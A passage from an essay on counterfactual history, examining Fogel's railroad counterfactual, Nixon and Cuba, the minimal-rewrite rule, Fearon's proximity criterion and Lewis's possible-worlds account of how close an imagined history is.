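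This objection is decisive against Fogel's argument about engines. His connecting principle was that the need for cheap transport leads to inventions that supply it. Americans had that need in the 1830s, and the steam locomotive met it, so the principle implies that the counterfactual's antecedent is false.

Lebow presents the early engine as Fogel's reason for thinking that growth would have been only slightly slower, but Fogel's estimate for 1890 did not depend on motor vehicles. Leunig lists his adjustments as extra canals, better roads and the abandonment of some farmland. Davis notes that Fogel allowed for no improvement in other transport for the long hauls. Fogel could therefore have withdrawn the engine and kept his figure. He could also have argued that leaving it out made the estimate more conservative, since any newly invented substitute would have reduced the loss. Tetlock and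 Belkin accepted that Elster had not proved Fogel's conclusion wrong. *Counterfactuals and the New Economic History* (1980), a reply to Elster, found little disagreement in principle between him and many of the economic historians he had criticized.

Elster requires a theory weak enough to allow the counterfactual's starting point and strong enough to give a clear conclusion. This requirement helps to distinguish Fogel's two arguments. The engine argument depends on a theory of invention that allows for the absence of railroads but predicts early cars, and Fogel had no such theory. The cost argument depends only on a theory of prices, which is compatible with a world without railroads because it doesn't predict which machines people will invent. It also gives a numerical answer.

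Still, Fogel's calculation has its own cotenability problem, because it removes the railroads but keeps the 1890 economy that had grown up around them. Fogel himself pointed out that assuming the same shipments exaggerates the saving from railroads. Some farms existed only because a railroad ran nearby, and carting their crops by wagon could have cost many times what the crops were worth. This error counts against his conclusion, so his argument can still hold despite it.

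Other facts that Fogel kept may have favored his conclusion. He assumed that canals could have carried far more freight without charging more, and critics answered that they might have become congested. The economic historian Paul David argued that cheap transport had let firms grow large and cut their costs, and that this benefit might be ten times the social saving. David named no industry in which this had happened, but Leunig suggests Sears, whose mail-order catalogue ran to 786 pages in 1897 and which needed fast, reliable delivery across the country. Canals could hardly have provided that. If David was right about the size of the effect, the economy of 1890 is not cotenable with the absence of railroads, and Fogel's 4.7 per cent is not an upper limit. This objection is more serious for Fogel than Elster's, which he could have met by dropping a sentence about engines.

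### A crisis without a cause

The early engine would have undermined the antecedent itself. An argument can also keep its antecedent but lose some other fact that it needs. Suppose Richard Nixon had won the 1960 presidential election, which he narrowly lost to Kennedy. Lebow grants that Nixon, more hawkish than Kennedy and without McNamara to restrain him, could reasonably be expected to have preferred an air strike to a blockade in October 1962.

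But in April 1961, Cuban exiles organized by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Castro. The landing soon faltered, and Kennedy refused to send American troops to save it. Nixon might well have sent them, for the same reasons that make the air strike believable. If those troops had overthrown Castro, Khrushchev would have had no communist Cuba to send missiles to.

In Goodman's terms, the presence of the missiles may not be cotenable with Nixon's election. To decide, a historian has to judge two more counterfactuals, that Nixon would have sent troops and that they would have won. Someone defending the claim that Nixon would have ordered the air strike could try to avoid this problem by stipulating that he was president and the missiles arrived anyway. But in most histories that fit this description, Nixon let the landing fail, so he was probably less hawkish than the real Nixon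 and therefore less likely to have ordered the strike.

A later antecedent works better. If McNamara had been ill in October 1962, the Bay of Pigs would still have gone exactly as it did. No equally late change could make Nixon president, because he held no office in 1962 and the next presidential election was two years away.

John Mueller's counterfactual of a Cold War without nuclear weapons has a similar fault. To find out whether the bomb had made a difference, Mueller went through the Cold War as it actually happened, including the Cuban missile crisis. Lebow, who credits the criticism to the political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman, asks why Khrushchev would have sent missiles with conventional warheads to Cuba. They could not have deterred the American invasion he wanted to prevent, and might have provoked it. Without the bomb there would probably have been no missile crisis, and Soviet-American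 relations would then have developed differently, in ways nobody can predict.

Mueller therefore can't use the missile crisis as a test of whether the superpowers would have stayed at peace without nuclear weapons. His thesis could still be right, because a world without the crisis lacks one of the most dangerous moments of the Cold War and might have been more peaceful. His other evidence needs the same scrutiny. He said both superpowers were satisfied with the status quo, but the status quo in Asia dated from 1945, when the war against Japan ended with two atomic bombs. Without them the war might have ended later, with Soviet troops in more of the region.

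Mueller need not explain his miracle, but he does have to deal with what it would have changed.

### How the change comes about

Anyone proposing a plausible-world counterfactual has to explain its antecedent, and the explanation may require enabling counterfactuals. For Nixon to face the missile crisis, he first has to win the election. Lebow thinks this would have required significant changes in American politics, and possibly abroad, which might have altered both countries' foreign policies. That is hard to reconcile with his remark about the narrow margin. A little bad weather in a few states might have been enough, and it would have left foreign policy unchanged until Nixon took office. Such a small enabling counterfactual doesn't weaken the argument, but what Nixon would have done as president does.

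In other cases the enabling change matters a great deal. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong asked whether history would have gone better if Britain had stood up to Hitler over Czechoslovakia in 1938. Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain was too sure of his policy of appeasement to change course, so Khong looked for a different prime minister. He found three known hawks who might realistically have held the office: Anthony Eden, Duff Cooper and Winston Churchill (Reiss, 2009, *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments, and Singular Causal Analysis in History*).

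This change strengthens the argument, because Hitler knew that any of the three would have taken a harder line. But it might also have led him to change his demands or their timing, so that the Munich conference never took place. That would weaken Khong's case less than the absence of the missiles weakens the air strike counterfactual. Khong concluded that confronting Hitler would have led to something no worse than the war that began in 1939, which could be true even without a conference at Munich.

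Sometimes historians find no acceptable enabling change. Lebow and Stein looked for something that could have made Kennedy warn Khrushchev more firmly before the Soviet build-up in Cuba began. Kennedy had no reason to suspect that missiles were coming, and with elections still months away he had little to gain at home from a warning. Reiss reads them as concluding that it was not worth asking what a firmer warning would have achieved. That seems too strict, because former officials and scholars had made confident claims about the effect a firmer Kennedy would have had, and such claims can be wrong even when the antecedent is unlikely.

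### When a surgical change is enough

The philosopher Veli Virmajoki, who wrote the Futures of Science commentary, objects to requiring that connecting principles be consistent with the antecedent. He imagines a culture of bacteria that doubles every hour, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. If there had been 8,000 instead of 4,000, there would have been 16,000 an hour later. The growth rate makes 8,000 impossible at that point, but the counterfactual is still clear. Similarly, if a car that hit a wall at 100 km/h had been going at 40, nobody would have been hurt. We imagine that the driver chose to go more slowly and leave the laws of physics unchanged, even if those laws and everything that had happened up to then required the car to be going at 100.

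In what Virmajoki calls a surgical intervention, we change one thing from outside and use our theories of the actual world to work out what follows. By this standard, Elster asked too much of Fogel, because a theory of innovation need not explain why the imagined world has no railroads. Reiss notes that Lewis's theory also inserts the antecedent, by a small miracle, whereas historians ask what earlier conditions would have produced it. Formal causal models like those in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) likewise distinguish a variable's causes from its effects.

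The objection succeeds when the connecting principles do not reverse the change and the rest of the argument does not need anything the change would have removed. Both conditions hold for the bacteria. Somebody could have added 4,000 from another dish, and the enlarged culture would have gone on doubling.

Virmajoki's main historical example is less secure. He proposes that if Einstein had not explained Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, scientists would not have believed in atoms. His principle is that scientists believe in things that explain what they observe. He admits that the same principle makes it unlikely that nobody would have found an explanation, but says we can still ask what would have happened without one. We can, but this changes the antecedent from Einstein not explaining the motion to nobody explaining it. Removing Einstein's 1905 paper is a single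 change, and its effect would not have lasted, because the physicist Marian Smoluchowski published his own explanation in 1906. To remove every explanation, we would have to keep intervening for as long as scientists kept looking.

Fogel's argument that engines would have arrived earlier without railroads fails for the same reason. Suppose we remove the first American railroads and apply his principle. Inventors still need to supply cheap transport, so they build railroads within a few years. Keeping railroads out until 1890 requires an obstacle that lasts sixty years, such as a legal ban. A ban could rescue the argument by giving inventors good reason to try something else, but Fogel would then need to say who imposed it and why they would have allowed cars. His cost estimate avoids this problem because it compares prices in a single year and doesn't depend on how people would have behaved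 in the decades before.

Whether the Nixon scenario undermines itself depends on the question it is meant to answer. A writer could use surgery to put Nixon in the White House on 16 October 1962, with the missiles already in Cuba and the Bay of Pigs in the past. That is a reasonable way to ask how much Kennedy's own judgement mattered during the crisis, but it can't show what would have happened if Nixon had won in 1960. The writer would also have to say whether McNamara is still defense secretary and whether Khrushchev has had time to form an opinion of the new president. Virmajoki accepts that writers must state what they hold fixed, but warns that the more they fix, the harder it becomes to find evidence, because fewer real cases resemble the imagined one. The Nixon scenario has this problem, since no president has ever taken over in the middle of a nuclear crisis.

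With surgery, Mueller doesn't have to explain why nobody built the bomb, but he still can't assume his missile crisis would happen, because Khrushchev's motive for sending the missiles depended on there being nuclear warheads to send. To keep the crisis, Mueller would have to intervene again and give Khrushchev some other reason to send missiles to Cuba.

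## How small must a change to history be?

Each extra change takes an imagined history further from anything historians have evidence about. The minimal-rewrite rule therefore requires an antecedent to alter as few well-established facts as possible. Levy points out that the rule applies only to the antecedent, because the historian is trying to find out how large the consequent would be. For example, a few hundred more votes in Florida would have won Al Gore the 2000 presidential election. That is a small change whether or not it would have prevented the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The political scientist Frank Harvey has argued that Gore would probably have gone to war too.

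Lebow attributes the reason for the rule to Max Weber, who he says argued that people's behaviour becomes less predictable the more a writer changes their values, goals and circumstances. Historians know a good deal about how Kennedy's advisers argued in October 1962, for example, but the records of those meetings are of little help if a writer changes the president, the enemy and the weapons. The reason is a good one whether or not it came from Weber. Reiss finds that Weber's essay doesn't explain how to remove a cause from the record, though Weber does speak of modifying only "one or a few" of the actual causes.

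Levy defends the rule by comparing counterfactuals to experiments. When historians imagine a case to compare with the actual one, each additional change they make is another possible explanation for a different outcome. Levy thinks some counterfactuals come close to changing only one thing.

Small changes also let historians make better use of the evidence. The philosopher Adrian Currie gives the example of Ada Lovelace, who in 1842 wrote a paper that included the first published computer program. Her mother had steered her towards mathematics to counteract the influence of her father, the poet Byron. To judge whether Lovelace would have written the paper if her mother had chosen philosophy instead, a historian can check whether a girl of her class could have studied philosophy, and whether her mother's plan was really what led her to mathematics. The answers limit what could have happened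 in the imagined past. Currie contrasts this with a comic in which Lovelace and the inventor Charles Babbage build his computer and fight crime with it. Archival evidence could do little to limit what happens in that story.

### Removing Reagan

A historian who wants to know how much Ronald Reagan contributed to the end of the Cold War might imagine the 1980s without him as president. John Hinckley shot Reagan in March 1981, ten weeks after his inauguration. Lebow proposes that the bullet lodge a few millimetres closer to a vital organ, which he prefers to a complicated story in which Reagan loses the 1980 election.

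Reagan carried 44 states in 1980, so a writer who wants him to lose has to change a lot. Perhaps Iran releases its American hostages before the vote and inflation falls a year early. But those successes would have strengthened Jimmy Carter at home and abroad, and he might have dealt differently with Moscow. If the Cold War then lasted longer, a historian couldn't tell whether the cause was Reagan's absence or Carter's success. If Reagan instead dies from the bullet, the voters, Congress and the Soviet leadership are all as they were on the morning of the shooting.

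The two antecedents also lead to different presidents. If Hinckley had killed Reagan, Vice-President George Bush would have succeeded him, whereas an election defeat would have kept Carter in office. The assassination is therefore the better test of Reagan's personal importance, but it can't show whether electing a conservative Republican mattered, because Americans would still have done that. An assassination also has effects of its own, such as public sympathy for the dead president's programme. Still, a death in office probably isolates a leader's influence about as well as anything in politics can. Levy cites Elizabeth Saunders's study of the change from Kennedy to Lyndon Johnson in 1963. She argued that it altered how the president perceived foreign threats, but few other causes of American policy.

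### Small by what measure?

The scenario about Hinckley's bullet requires a smaller change than the election story by any measure, so comparing the two doesn't reveal an ambiguity in the rule. In *Forbidden Fruit* (2010), Lebow describes minimal rewrites as small, credible changes close in time to the outcome. That description combines at least three measures, and a change that is small by one can be large by another. Levy adds the corollary that a rewrite is better the more likely its antecedent was beforehand and the less likely the actual event was.

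Any of three changes to history might have prevented the war that began in Europe in September 1939. In the first, Neville Chamberlain decides to confront Hitler during the Czechoslovak crisis of September 1938. In the second, a known hawk such as Winston Churchill has replaced Chamberlain before the crisis. In the third, Hitler dies in the summer of 1930 in a traffic accident that he in fact barely survived.

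| Antecedent | Facts changed at the outset | Importance of what changes | Time before the war | Probability beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamberlain changes his mind | One | British policy in one crisis | One year | Very low |
| A hawk replaces Chamberlain | Several | The British leadership | A year or more | Low but realistic |
| Hitler dies on the road | One | German politics from 1930 | Nine years | Substantial, given the crash |

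Chamberlain's change of mind does at least as well as the other two changes on every measure except probability. Yet it is the one Khong rejected, because Chamberlain was too sure of appeasement. Hitler's death is the most probable of the three, but it would not help a historian judge whether Britain should have stood firm in 1938, since without Hitler there might have been no crisis that year.

Counting is the weakest of these measures because facts don't come in natural units. "Churchill was prime minister in September 1938" is one short sentence, but it requires Chamberlain to have left office and the Conservative party to have accepted a man many of its members distrusted. A writer could make almost any antecedent look minimal by putting it in a single sentence.

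Lebow accepts that writers should follow the rule where they can, but thinks the kind of change matters more than the number. Several small, realistic changes may make a better antecedent than one unrealistic change, especially if they lead more directly to the consequent. By this standard, replacing Chamberlain with Churchill is better than changing Chamberlain's mind. Max Weber's reason for the rule supports the same choice. Historians know what Churchill thought about Hitler in 1938, so they can argue about what he would have done. They have no such evidence about a Chamberlain who had lost faith in appeasement, and would need to know why he had lost it before they could predict what he would do next.

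Lebow also objects to the kind of change in Pascal's suggestion that history would have been different if Cleopatra had had a different nose. The change is tiny, and it might have mattered if Mark Antony had then not fallen in love with her. Lebow calls it arbitrary because there is no reason for her to have been less attractive. But there was no reason for Hinckley's bullet to go a few millimetres further either. A better objection is that the change comes too early. Cleopatra would have had the different nose from birth, so her whole life before she met Antony might have gone differently, whereas changing the bullet's path alters nothing before the afternoon Hinckley fired it.

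Game theory offers a more formal test for decisions. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own. A choice that belongs to no equilibrium requires somebody to act against their own interests, so Levy doesn't count it as a minimal rewrite. But many games have several equilibria, and he accepts a switch from one to another. Driving on the left and driving on the right, for example, are both equilibria. By this test, a Britain that drives on the right is a minimal rewrite even though millions of people would behave differently every day, because each person's behaviour would still make sense.

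No single measure of a change's size seems right for every purpose, but trying to apply the rule can still be useful. Levy, for example, asks whether the United States would have entered the First World War if Germany had not used submarines against merchant ships. To decide whether removing those attacks would be a small change, a historian has to find out why German leaders chose them and how much risk they were willing to take.

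### Darwin overboard

The philosopher Helen Zhao, in *Counterfactual History & The Minimal Rewrite Rule*, defends the rule as a way of finding the parts of the past where counterfactual reasoning works. The simplest way to learn what a cause does is to change it and see what else changes. This is reliable only if the change has no side effects that also influence the outcome. Zhao calls a system *modular* when each cause has only one effect, though an effect may have several causes. For example, someone who touches a hot stove and burns a hand can be confident that the stove caused the burn, because touching it did nothing else that could have caused one.

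Zhao argues that modularity comes in degrees, whereas sceptics assume that nothing in history is modular. The rule, she says, directs historians towards the more modular cases. Her argument relies on what Currie calls *historicity*, the way a long series of events can make one outcome very likely and close off the alternatives. His example is the enormous size of sauropod dinosaurs, which resulted from their body shape, their egg-laying, pressure from predators and other developments in a particular order. Small sauropods would require changes to many of these, and each change would have had other effects. So when a counterfactual needs a large rewrite, Zhao infers that the outcome belongs to a tightly connected system, in which historians cannot vary one cause without changing others. She offers this as a hypothesis to check case by case.

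The weakness in the hypothesis is that the size of a rewrite depends on what must change before the antecedent, while modularity depends on what changes as a result of it. Killing Hitler in 1930 would have required almost no change to earlier events, but it would have affected German politics, the economy, the army and millions of lives. Zhao's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust large rewrites, but a much weaker reason to trust small ones.

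Her main test case has the same difficulty. In *Darwin Deleted* (2013), the historian of science Peter Bowler imagined the history of biology without Charles Darwin. The book opens with Darwin being washed off the deck of HMS Beagle one stormy night in 1832, according to Marek Kohn's review, *The Evolution of a Theory*. Bowler concludes that educated people would still have accepted evolution by 1900, but without natural selection as its mechanism. He also concludes that there would have been less conflict between science and religion without Darwin's picture of a cruel and wasteful nature, and that racism and Nazism would probably have arisen anyway.

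The historian Robert Richards rejected Bowler's argument. He said nobody can predict the result of removing so important a cause. If even a butterfly's wing can have unforeseeable effects, the loss of Darwin "must shatter all expectations". He also said another naturalist, such as Alfred Russel Wallace, would probably have arrived at a very similar theory. Zhao treats this second objection as an application of the minimal-rewrite rule, because Bowler needs a nineteenth century in which nobody else found natural selection, which means changing what historians know about Darwin's contemporaries.

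But Richards's two objections conflict. If Wallace would have supplied much the same theory, as Richards predicts, then Darwin's death would have had fairly predictable results. The point about Wallace also doesn't show that Bowler broke the rule, at least as Levy states it, because one drowning in 1832 is about as small as an antecedent can be. Richards is instead disputing the connecting principle, the claim that without Darwin nobody would have made natural selection central to biology.

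Currie noticed that Zhao's wording of the rule could mean either that the antecedent must be small or that the step from the antecedent to the consequent must be small. He thinks the difference doesn't matter much, because writers usually choose outlandish antecedents to reach outlandish consequents. It does matter for *Darwin Deleted*, which has a tiny antecedent but whose consequent is a different history of biology lasting decades.

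Whether Bowler is right depends on how much influence Wallace would have had without Darwin. Wallace worked out natural selection independently, and his 1858 essay prompted Darwin to publish. But he was a travelling collector with few connections in London, and he had far less evidence than Darwin had gathered over twenty years. Bowler could therefore concede that Wallace would have had the idea and still argue that few people would have listened. This is an ordinary historical dispute about evidence, and measuring the size of the antecedent doesn't help to settle it. *Darwinian we are not*, an essay on Bowler's book, makes the separate criticism that Bowler had to play down contingency, which many people think is the point of counterfactual history, to keep his world without Darwin plausible.

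### Fearon's proximity criterion

In his chapter of Tetlock and Belkin's 1996 volume, Fearon proposed a stricter rule that also covers the step from antecedent to consequent. Under his *proximity criterion*, researchers should consider only counterfactuals in which the antecedent seems likely to bring about the consequent and little else. The mechanisms linking the two must be well understood, and the two must be close enough in time and, in some sense, in space that different mechanisms don't interact and produce chaos.

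Supposing that Reagan died in 1981 satisfies the minimal-rewrite rule, but the claim that the Cold War would then have lasted into the 1990s fails Fearon's test. Ten years separate the two events, and in that time three Soviet leaders died and Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. The test would allow the undisputed claim that Bush would have become president that day, and probably some claims about the following weeks, such as which of Reagan's advisers Bush would have kept. It would not allow an answer to the more interesting question of how Reagan's death would have affected the end of the Cold War.

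The political scientist Steven Weber thought the criterion encouraged researchers to stay near the edges of existing theories and vary only familiar causes, "the ones that we think we know are tied into causal paths". He also objected that it assumes they can recognize a minimal change and already understand most of its consequences. If they knew that much, he wrote, "we would no longer need counterfactuals". Lebow agrees, and doubts that any counterfactual could make only one small change and still be powerful enough to test a theory.

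Weber's point about prior knowledge is a strong objection to the requirement that an antecedent cause "little else", because nobody can confirm that without knowing all the antecedent's effects. It is a weaker objection to the requirement that mechanisms be well understood, because general knowledge of a mechanism doesn't supply the answer in a particular case. A historian may understand very well how a vice-president takes over and still have to work out what Bush would have done about arms control.

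Levy adopts a milder version, in which historians may follow longer chains of events if they admit that their conclusions become much less certain. That seems right. Confidence should fall with distance in time, but it would be strange to allow a claim about the spring of 1981 and rule out the same kind of claim about the following year.

### Causes that small changes cannot reach

Even in Levy's version, the minimal-rewrite rule mainly suits causes that could easily have been different, such as who won a close election or which way the wind blew during a battle. As Lebow's example of a democratic Russia showed, it rarely suits structural causes, which usually develop slowly.

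Levy finds the same problem in the claim that there would have been no Cold War if the Soviet Union had been a democracy. The opposite thesis is just as hard to test. Fearon describes how a scholar might argue that Russia's position among the great powers, not its communist government, explained its foreign policy. This scholar has to show that any government in Moscow would have made much the same choices, which also requires imagining a Russia without the Soviet regime.

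One way out is to make a small change much earlier. In April 1917 the German government let Lenin cross its territory by train on his way home from exile in Switzerland. If it had refused, the Bolsheviks might not have taken power that autumn, and Russia might have become a democracy. This change is small because it requires only that a few officials make a different decision, which they could easily have done. But by 1945 the imagined Russia would have had 28 years of different history, and might never have fought Hitler. Lebow acknowledges that small changes could alter structures over a long period, but says that theorists reject such long chains because nobody can trace their side effects. So a writer who wants a different structure has to choose between a large change shortly before the outcome and a small one long before it, and neither isolates the structural cause.

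Limiting counterfactuals to small changes can also bias conclusions, because historians who study only assassinations, elections and storms may come to believe that such events decide history. The diplomatic historian Paul Schroeder complained that major counterfactuals change too much to explain what happened and minor ones change too little. Levy answers that some minor events, such as the murder at Sarajevo, may have had enormous consequences, and that a small change is informative even when it makes no difference. For example, if Harvey is right that Gore would also have invaded Iraq, the war probably had causes deeper than George W. Bush's personality. But this is only indirect evidence for structural causes, because it suggests that replacing the president would not have prevented the war without identifying what would have.

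Schroeder started from the outcome and asked what would have had to be different for Europe to avoid war in 1914, rather than choosing a small change and asking where it would have led. He concluded that the war was unavoidable because the necessary changes were too many and too difficult. This method uses the size of the necessary changes to measure how firmly an outcome was fixed, and it lets a historian include structural causes among the things that would have had to change. Lebow applies much the same measure to the same war, but thinks a wrong turn by the archduke's driver was enough to make the difference between peace and war.

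## Does the logic of possible worlds support the rule of minimal change?

Philosophers developed their own version of minimal change in the 1960s and 1970s to explain what makes a counterfactual true or false. It looks so much like the historians' rule that one may seem to justify the other.

A *possible world* is a complete way that things could have been, including everything that ever happens. The actual world is one of them. In another, everything matches our history until 28 June 1914, when Franz Ferdinand's driver keeps to the planned route. In others there are no people, or no planets. Philosophers disagree about whether such worlds really exist, but we can reason with them without settling that.

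Lewis (1981), in *Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics for Counterfactuals*, gives the example of looking in a pocket for a penny. If the pocket contains a penny, the search would succeed. We ignore the worlds in which it fails because they differ from ours for no good reason. If the pocket is empty, it stays empty in the imagined search, so the search would fail.

Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, built on a suggestion by the philosopher Frank Ramsey about how people decide whether to believe an "if" sentence. They add the antecedent to their beliefs, adjust the others only as far as consistency requires, and check whether the consequent is then true. Stalnaker turned this test for belief into a condition for truth by replacing the adjusted beliefs with a possible world:

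- "If A had been true, C would have been true" is true when C is true in the closest possible world where A is true.

The closest world is the one that makes A true and otherwise differs least from ours. Stalnaker assumed that there is always exactly one. Lewis allowed ties and required C to hold in all the closest worlds. For example, if the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, they might both have been French or both Italian, and neither possibility seems closer to the actual world. So on Lewis's version it is false that they would both have been French.

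Goodman looked for a rule about which facts to keep when we suppose that somebody struck a match. On this theory, we keep the facts that still hold in the closest worlds where somebody strikes it. This avoids the circularity Goodman ran into only if we can say what makes a world close without relying on counterfactuals, and Stalnaker left that problem open.

### Why one more fact can reverse the verdict

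If John Wilkes Booth had failed to kill Abraham Lincoln in April 1865, Lincoln would have been president that June. Nolan gives this as a plausible counterfactual in *The Possibilities of History* and notes that there was no second gunman. But if Booth had failed and a second gunman had killed Lincoln a week later, Lincoln would not have been president in June.

Both claims are true even though the extra premise overturns the conclusion, which never happens in ordinary deduction. The closest worlds in which Booth fails contain no second gunman, because adding one would be a needless change. The longer antecedent is about more distant worlds, where the outcome is different.

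A chain of counterfactual claims can fail for the same reason. Stalnaker's example is J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI. If Hoover had been born a Russian, he would have been a communist, and if he had been a communist, he would have been a traitor. It doesn't follow that a Russian-born Hoover would have been a traitor, because the claim about treason concerns an American who turned communist.

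To link two steps safely, a historian has to keep the first supposition in the second step: if A, then B; and if A and B, then C. Someone arguing from a Nixon victory in 1960 to a war over Cuba in 1962 therefore needs evidence about how Khrushchev would have responded to Nixon. The claim that he would have retaliated against an air strike by Kennedy isn't enough.

### The button that Nixon didn't press

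The theory seems to fail when a small act would have had enormous effects. In 1975 the philosopher Kit Fine gave the example of President Nixon and the nuclear button. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war. But no such war happened, so a world where he presses the button and a fault stops the launch resembles ours far more than one where the war happens. If closeness means resemblance, the theory implies that the launch would have failed.

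This would also be a serious problem for historians. The altered history most like ours is usually one in which events soon return to their old course, so almost no cause would seem to have mattered.

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, replied that closeness is not ordinary resemblance. He started from counterfactuals that people confidently accept and looked for a kind of closeness that would make them true. For the sake of argument, he assumed that the laws of nature are deterministic, so two worlds that obey the same laws are either exactly alike at all times or never exactly alike. He also assumed that the button works perfectly and that nobody can stop the attack. He then compared several worlds in which Nixon presses the button.

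| What happens | Breaches of natural law | Exact match with actual history |
|---|---|---|
| A few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, he presses the button and war follows | One small | The whole past until shortly before |
| No law fails, but the past was different all along | None | None |
| The neurons fire, he presses the button and the signal vanishes in the wire | Two small | The past only; the future is similar for a while |
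| The neurons fire, he presses the button and every trace of the act vanishes | One small, one enormous | The past, and the future from soon afterwards |

The extra firing of neurons is a *small miracle*, a slight, local breach of the actual world's laws. Small miracles are unrelated to miracle-world counterfactuals. If the laws are deterministic, Franz Ferdinand's survival would have required a small miracle, even though it was an entirely realistic possibility.

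In *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett considered solving this by banning miracles, which would keep the signal in the wire. But under deterministic laws, a different present would then require a different past at every earlier moment. Lewis, crediting Bennett, points out that we know far too little to work out what would be true in that case.

When the signal vanishes, traces of the act remain. Nixon's fingerprints are on the button, a tape has recorded the click, and he has drunk more gin. Lewis thinks such differences would probably grow. Nixon's memoirs might be more sanctimonious and lead a few readers to make different decisions. Restoring history exactly would take many more miracles to remove the fingerprints, Nixon's memories, the sound on the tape and the light that has left through the window.

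Lewis wanted the world with the war to come out closest, and found that this required four priorities, in descending order:

1. Avoid large, widespread and varied breaches of law.
2. Maximize the region of space and time in which the facts match exactly.
3. Avoid even small, local breaches of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate resemblance, even in things that people care about greatly.

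Stopping the signal requires a second small miracle and achieves only approximate resemblance, so it makes the world less close. Erasing every trace achieves an exact match but requires an enormous miracle.

Lewis designed these weights to fit the Nixon case, so their success there is weak evidence for them. Lewis wanted the future, but not the past, to depend on the present. *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence*, by Elga, argues that the weights don't produce this result in many ordinary cases involving irreversible physical processes.

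Historians don't need the weights, because Lewis also describes a simpler method. The historian keeps the actual past until shortly before the antecedent, changes only what the antecedent requires, and then works out what would follow under the actual laws of nature. Lewis rejected this as a general theory because it rules out time travel by definition and can't handle suppositions without a date, such as kangaroos having no tails, but neither problem matters to someone writing about 1914.

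### A small departure with any effect

Under both the weights and the recipe, an imagined history should depart from the actual one late and with little disturbance, but resembling the actual one afterwards doesn't count in its favor. A nuclear war is about as large an effect as pressing a button could have, but its size doesn't count against the claim that pressing the button would have caused it. The logic therefore doesn't support Fearon's demand that an antecedent bring about the consequent and little else. That demand may be sensible advice about what historians can know, but a counterfactual that fails to meet it can still be true.

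Lewis's theory also doesn't favour small antecedents, because it compares worlds in which the *same* antecedent holds. It implies that someone who supposes a Cold War without nuclear weapons should add no needless changes, but not that they should suppose something smaller instead. Currie, in *try and say things that have a reasonable chance of being true*, accepts that Lewis's theory and the minimal-rewrite rule have different purposes. The theory is about when counterfactuals are true, and the rule is about which ones historians should consider.

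Currie's title roughly sums up the rule as he sees it. A large rewrite of history can come about in many ways, so it is often unclear which possible worlds are closest to ours, and it would be remarkable if most of them had the same result. This is a good reason to prefer small rewrites, though it allows exceptions. Nolan observes that if North Korea had carried out a successful nuclear strike on South Korea in 2013, other countries would have condemned it. The strike is a drastic change, but the result is the same in every realistic version of it.

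Lewis's approach also conflicts with some of the reasoning that historians use. In an example he borrows, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there must have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis calls this a *back-tracking* argument. He thinks people accept such arguments in special contexts and then return to assuming that the past would have been the same.

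Khong back-tracked by replacing Chamberlain with a hawk to ask what confronting Hitler in 1938 would have achieved. Under Lewis's weighting of similarities, the closest world is probably one where a few neurons fire in Chamberlain's brain and he confronts Hitler himself, because that preserves more of the actual past. Khong's version is easier to support with evidence, but it answers a slightly different question, about a Britain whose leader was already inclined to resist.

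The gap between the two approaches narrows if the imagined history starts to diverge some time before the event in question. Lewis himself saw the need for this transition period. A match lying a foot from the box could not have crossed that distance instantly, so the change has to begin a little before the strike. Nolan, in *Causal Counterfactuals and Impossible Worlds*, compares this to a driver who might have taken an earlier exit. The driver would have changed lanes and signalled rather than swerved at the last minute. Nolan admits that how long the transition should be is an unsolved problem. A match needs a second or so, but a new foreign policy may need months, and then the historian once again has to look for enabling counterfactuals.

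Nolan also objects to the miracles. Having lunch at a different café would not have required a breach of natural law, and people who regret what they did blame their actions, not the laws of physics. The objection is a serious problem for a theory of counterfactuals under determinism, but it matters less to historians, who can describe a bullet taking a slightly different path without saying what that would have required physically.

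### Close, likely and knowable

A historian who calls a counterfactual plausible may mean that the world it describes is close to ours, that its antecedent was likely beforehand, or that we can tell what would have followed. A counterfactual often meets one of these conditions but not another. Nolan points out that when someone flips two coins, one head and one tail is more probable than two heads, but nobody would call two heads a more remote possibility.

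The closest way for something to happen may be an unlikely one. The philosopher Alan Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025), imagines a traveller who arrives a minute early after a long journey. The way of getting lost that most resembles the actual journey is a very brief wrong turn. So if closeness means ordinary resemblance, the traveller would still have arrived on time if they had got lost. But the most likely mistake may have been to miss a turn-off, which would have caused a long delay.

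Lewis's weights have a similar problem because they favor late departures from actual history. Hájek supposes that he did not click his fingers at any time last year. By Lewis's weights, if he had clicked them, he would have done it at midnight on New Year's Eve, because the latest possible moment preserves the most actual history. Likewise, if the billions of other people who didn't click their fingers had done so, they would all have clicked in unison at midnight.

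We can construct a historical version with Reagan. If he had died during his first term, the weights imply that the closest world is one where he died in the last moments of the term, in January 1985. A death that late would tell us almost nothing about his influence on those four years. He was much more likely to have died in March 1981, when Hinckley shot him. The solution is to specify in the antecedent that he died then, from the bullet, which is another argument for Tetlock and Belkin's criterion of clarity.

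How well we can know a scenario's effects also doesn't always match how small a departure it needs or how likely it was. Hitler's death in the 1930 traffic accident needed only a small departure and was quite likely, but its effects by 1939 are very hard to know. The North Korean strike was unlikely, but its first diplomatic effects are easy to predict.

Nolan thinks some counterfactual questions have no correct answer, such as who would have been president of the United States in 1990 if Lincoln had survived. Many complete histories are equally good candidates for what would have happened, and the president is not the same in all of them. More research could not settle the question, although something broader might still be true in all of these histories, such as that the United States lasted until 1990.

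Much historical work doesn't need a single closest world. Nolan uses the broader idea of a *historical alternative*, any course of events that differs from the actual one. Some alternatives were feasible at the time, and some would have come about if a particular thing had been different. To explain why a general war broke out in 1914 but not during the Agadir crisis of 1911, a historian can ask whether there was any feasible route to war in 1911, without having to say which route events would have taken.

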